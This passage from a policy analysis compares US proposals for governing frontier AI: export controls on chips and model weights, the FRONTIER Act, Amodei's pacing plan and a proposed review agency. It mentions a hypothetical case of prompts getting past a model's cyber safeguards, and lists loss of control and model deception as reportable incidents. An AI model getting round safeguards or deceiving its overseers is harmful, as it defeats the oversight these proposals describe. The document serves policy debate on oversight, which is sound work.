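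The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page on The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which had already received a companion bill, S. 3519. Neither had passed the Senate by early December. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access. The bill's supporters and neutral analysts both describe it in terms that help the critics' case. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, says the bill closes a "dangerous loophole" and extends the 2018 law. The Congressional Research Service's summary, which appears in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, also says the bill broadens the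 scope of export controls.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, House members Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. They made a similar assumption, that existing controls did not adequately cover rented chips. Their bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, as IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports.

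Commerce could answer that a 2026 vote by one chamber is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. The supporters were also thinking about chips, and their belief that the law did not cover rented chips does not settle how it applies to a hosted model.

The November rule gives each side another argument. BIS restricted remote use without waiting for the bill, so it already had more power than talk of a loophole implied. But it did so by regulating shipments and changes of use, as one would expect if it doubted that it could regulate access alone. It may instead have chosen this method because it was less likely to be challenged in court.

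If the bill became law, BIS could require licences for Chinese companies that rent chips in Virginia. It could also defend an order like the one against Anthropic more easily, because it would no longer have to argue that answering a prompt sends the model abroad. Disputes might remain over free speech and over whether a user who only receives answers has "access" to the model as an item.

### Whether chip controls can replace weight controls

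The new threshold is low enough to make it very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence. At full theoretical speed, 750 of the chips in the earlier example perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so they would take more than four years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold of the old weight control. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time, but chips usually run well below full speed in real training. A Chinese developer could stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected data centres. But it would have to connect the rented chips to train one large model, and BIS might then count them together.

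Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model, and a few more would provide working space. A Chinese company that obtained the weights could run more than 20 copies on 750 rented chips, and could rent more chips in other data centres because the copies don't need to be connected.

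That would not be enough to serve millions of customers, and it would limit how many problems a foreign intelligence service could work on at once. But it would be more than enough to search one power company's software for flaws. Chip controls therefore limit how widely someone can use stolen or purchased weights, but they do not prevent serious harm.

Chip controls are also more practical to enforce than weight controls. Few companies make advanced chips, and a shipment of thousands is hard to hide completely. Copying a two-terabyte file of weights takes less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection and leaves the original in place. However, chip controls can't detect or reverse the loss of a model's weights.

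The chip controls also allow some exports to China. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would deny licences for certain chips going to China and Macau and began judging applications case by case, according to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. China is also developing its own AI chips.

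Chinese companies released GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026 despite years of chip controls. The controls may partly explain why such models trail American ones by several months, but nobody can tell from the gap alone how much of it is due to a shortage of chips. If Chinese developers relied heavily on rented chips abroad, the November rule could widen the gap.

Because BIS never enforced the weight control, its repeal probably changes little in the short term. The main practical loss is the security standard for weights stored abroad. Because of the exclusion for US companies, an American cloud provider can fill a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips. An American developer may want to run its best closed model there to give customers in Asia faster answers, which requires copying the weights to Malaysia. The 2025 rule would have required the data centre to meet BIS's security guidelines,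 but the export regulations now let the developer decide how to protect the copy.

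## Proposals for a review set by law

From June 2026, members of Congress, policy researchers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed ways to replace or strengthen the government's voluntary review of AI models. The strictest plans would let an agency block a release or a training run, while the least strict would add outside assessors to the existing process. Congress had enacted none of them by early December. Critics argue that mandatory rules would protect the large companies that ask for them, and that an administration could use the rules against developers it dislikes.

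### A new agency or outside assessors

Rasser, who criticised the June order against Anthropic for relying on one company's claim about another's product, proposed a permanent AI security review agency. Congress would create it by statute and give it emergency powers designed for AI models, with proportionate remedies. The agency would treat every developer alike, and would need enough money and staff and protection from political and industry pressure. Rasser also wants a path to mutual recognition with allies. If the agency accepted British test results, for example, a developer would not have to wait for American and British tests one after the other.

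The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 but change who assesses models and how trusted partners are chosen. It objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Defense Department would therefore appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, though federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to a model. These criteria would be based on the functions the partners perform.

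The research centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They are less independent of the Defense Department, which sponsors many of them and includes the NSA. They could probably find technical errors in the NSA's tests, but they would be less able to resist a decision the department's leaders wanted for political reasons.

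### Amodei's plan

On 10 June, two days before the order against his company, Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and other serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. The technology writer Michael Parekh describes several of them in more detail in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026):

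- **Risk assessments:** Developers would assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run through a defined administrative process.
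- **Embedded evaluators:** Outside experts would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as bank examiners do.
- **A speed limit:** A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** An agency could hold back models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

The speed limit is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A developer that trained two such models a year would wait 28 days a year under Anthropic's policy and up to 180 under a 90-day rule. Its researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

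Parekh thinks the powers over training come close to a "license to train", because an agency could stop a model without showing an imminent danger. The case for acting so early is that a company may make its most dangerous decisions long before release. Leicht's example, in *Send Them In*, is how the company sets up a training run. He wants permanent overseers who can read internal messages and logs and question executives.

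Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

### A published export-control entry

BIS could act without Congress by using its *0Y521 series*, the temporary numbers for items it has not yet classified permanently. The Y stands for a letter that shows the type of item. BIS treats weights as technology, so their entry would be 0E521. To add an entry, BIS needs the agreement of the State and Defense departments. It must also find that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify controlling it. Exporters then need a licence for every destination except Canada.

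Such an entry would apply the same technical criteria to every developer, unlike the June letter, which named two models from one company. It would also be narrower than the letter, which covered Canadians too. Its legal basis would be stronger for copies of the weights than for remote use, which may not count as an export.

A 0Y521 entry lasts a year, and BIS can ordinarily extend it twice, by a year each time. Open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, according to recent estimates. If an entry restricted the abilities of today's best closed models, anyone might therefore be able to download an open model with those abilities before the entry's first year ended.

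### Bills in Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Its five original cosponsors include Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each tier of developers in the table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

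| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register with Commerce, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and report regularly on the risks of internal use |
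| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed outside assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors, called *independent verification organizations*, which would report to Commerce at least every six months. Under the bill's main testing provisions, developers assess their own models, disclose how far they used outside testers, and publish the results by the day of release. These provisions don't require developers to submit each model to the government before release.

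If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until 30 June to write the main rules. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks by January 2028. Very large developers would need an assessor starting one year after Commerce licensed the first one, so probably not before mid-2028.

Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have worked on a stronger bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. They would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

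### The designs compared

The table compares the other five designs.

| | Rasser's agency | Federation's changes | Amodei's plan | 0Y521 entry | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | New law | Changes to the review under an executive order | New law | Existing export law | New law |
| Trigger | A security concern about a frontier model | The NSA's classified cyber threshold | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Export of an item with listed features | Training computation and company size |
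| Who examines the model | A new agency | Federally funded centres | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | BIS, with two other departments, sets the criteria | The developer, with outside auditors and assessors |
| Remedies | Emergency measures in proportion to the risk | Persuasion | Blocking a release or training run | Refusing an export licence | Include fines and court orders |
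| Appeal | Courts, unless Congress limits their role | The order creates no enforceable rights | Through a defined process | To the head of BIS, against a refused licence | Developers can contest fines in court |
| Publicity | A standard process instead of private talks | Public criteria for trusted partners | Disclosure of serious incidents | A public entry | Public frameworks and reports, with redactions |
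| Protection against capture | Safeguards in the law | Assessors take no money from developers | Outside evaluators with inside access | The same criteria for everyone | Assessors must show they are independent of the industry |

The designs also differ in how they handle weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors could see any systems and records they reasonably need, subject to the developer's security rules. They could therefore examine a model on the developer's premises without taking a copy. Embedded evaluators could do the same under Amodei's plan. The Federation's research centres could run classified tests in their own secure buildings, but this would create an extra copy of the weights that would have to be guarded.

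The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident. It permits open release but counts publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a developer that first offers a model as a service and later posts the weights would have to publish a new report. The reported August framework leaves this case unclear. The 0Y521 entry would do little about open models, because the export regulations generally don't cover published weights.

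Amodei's plan could affect an open model earliest, since an agency could stop its training before the weights were ready to publish. His plan and the FRONTIER Act also cover models that a company uses only internally. An export-control entry would affect such a model mainly when the company gave its weights to foreign staff or sent them abroad.

### A safeguard failure three days after launch

Suppose a very large developer releases a model on a Monday. On Thursday, a company that uses it reports that a few prompts get past the model's cyber safeguards.

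Under the **FRONTIER Act**, the company could send a confidential report to the under secretary, who may review reports from the public but does not have to. The developer might have no duty to report the problem, because a failed safeguard isn't on the bill's list of critical safety incidents. The list covers unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The developer would have 72 hours to report if, for example, an attacker had used the prompts to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

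The developer's outside assessor could still investigate, recommend a fix and inform Commerce. If the developer had ignored its own published framework, the attorney general could seek a fine and a court order. These steps would create a good record of what went wrong, but they could take too long if attackers were already using the prompts.

**Rasser's agency** would conduct its own investigation of the report. It would get the prompts from the company, repeat the test, try the same prompts on other models and hear the developer's side. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress gave the agency three remedies: an order to fix the flaw by a deadline, a limit on who may use the model, and a suspension that expires after a week unless the agency justifies an extension.

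If weaker models gave the same answers to the prompts, the agency would probably order a fix. If the prompts let only this model carry out complete attacks, the agency could limit its use to vetted organisations. The agency could suspend the model during testing if it had evidence of attacks in progress. In June, Anthropic published a comparison of this kind only after 18 days of shutdown, and Anthropic had run the tests itself.

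The agency would need staff who could run these tests at short notice, day or night. Without them, it would have to choose between waiting and acting on a claim it had not checked, as officials had to in June.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which is when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. Terry reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

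The charge has some force because Anthropic already does part of what the law would require. It has embedded evaluators and its own waiting period, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. It had also gone public less than two weeks before the essay appeared, and a reputation for safety may help it win customers. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race. But he also called unrestrained competition between a few companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He worried that the industry would regulate itself, whereas Sacks objected to the regulation.

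Amodei acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation before. His plan is the better defence. Companies that want protection often ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, or for immunity from lawsuits if they comply. Amodei opposes immunity and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A limit on capability would also stop the leading developer first and give its competitors time to catch up.

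Mowshowitz, who supports much stricter rules, considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". If Congress copied those practices into law, Anthropic could influence the standard without weakening any particular rule.

Capture could also happen later, through the assessors. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own assessors, who may hesitate to upset a client. Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if it found that models the assessor had verified were unsafe, unless the assessor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, but developers could still look for the most lenient one. Anthropic's June proposal would reduce this "evaluator shopping" with a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads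 like a Cold War playbook*.

Rasser argues that without an agency, the government is already open to capture through private claims such as Amazon's in June. This is a good argument for a formal process, though a badly designed agency could still get its information and staff mainly from the largest developers.

### The cost to smaller developers

The FRONTIER Act puts its most expensive duties on companies with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. The bill wouldn't cover most start-ups at all, because they don't train models with 10^26 operations.

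One of the bill's definitions counts the computation used for the original model as well as any later fine-tuning. On one reading, a start-up that fine-tuned a very large open model would have trained a frontier model, even if it added very little computation itself. It would then have to publish a report on each new model and could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computation a developer adds, but that would exempt a company that made a safe open model dangerous using little computation.

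The threshold could also become too high. The under secretary could raise it but not lower it, even if more efficient training methods made models below it dangerous. Under Anthropic's June proposal, its criteria would be reviewed every year, and capability tests would eventually replace computation.

### Political misuse

An agency with the power to block models could punish a company for its politics. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when Commerce acted in June, and an agency that could stop training would have had more power over the company than Commerce did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses assessors, without the Senate confirmation that officials of this rank usually need. A president who controlled the secretary could influence who assesses developers.

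Supporters of a formal process can reply that officials have already acted without one. A law could require written reasons, deadlines and court review, none of which Anthropic had before it switched off its models. The Senate draft would let developers challenge a block in federal court, which is the clearest of these protections, but a developer might lose months of sales while waiting for a ruling. An automatic expiry date for emergency orders would help more, because officials would have to justify a restriction again to keep it.

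### The case for keeping review voluntary

Voluntary review is quicker to change than a law, and leading developers have shown some restraint without being legally required to. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on capability, but according to Parekh they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

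These examples also show the weakness of relying on goodwill. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that expects its competitors to continue has a reason to make its next delay shorter. Under a common rule, American developers would not fall behind one another by delaying, though they could still fall behind Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing the American frontier would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil or steal.

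Mandatory review also achieves little if the reviewers are overwhelmed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a June proposal from OpenAI for compulsory CAISI tests before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have released it if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would have depended on CAISI's capacity to keep up. The institute thought that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing might be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

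Congress has little time left to act on the current bills. The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Democrats disagree with many Republicans over how far federal rules should override state laws, but some Republicans also object to such an override. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" when the House discussed an earlier draft in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Any new law would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
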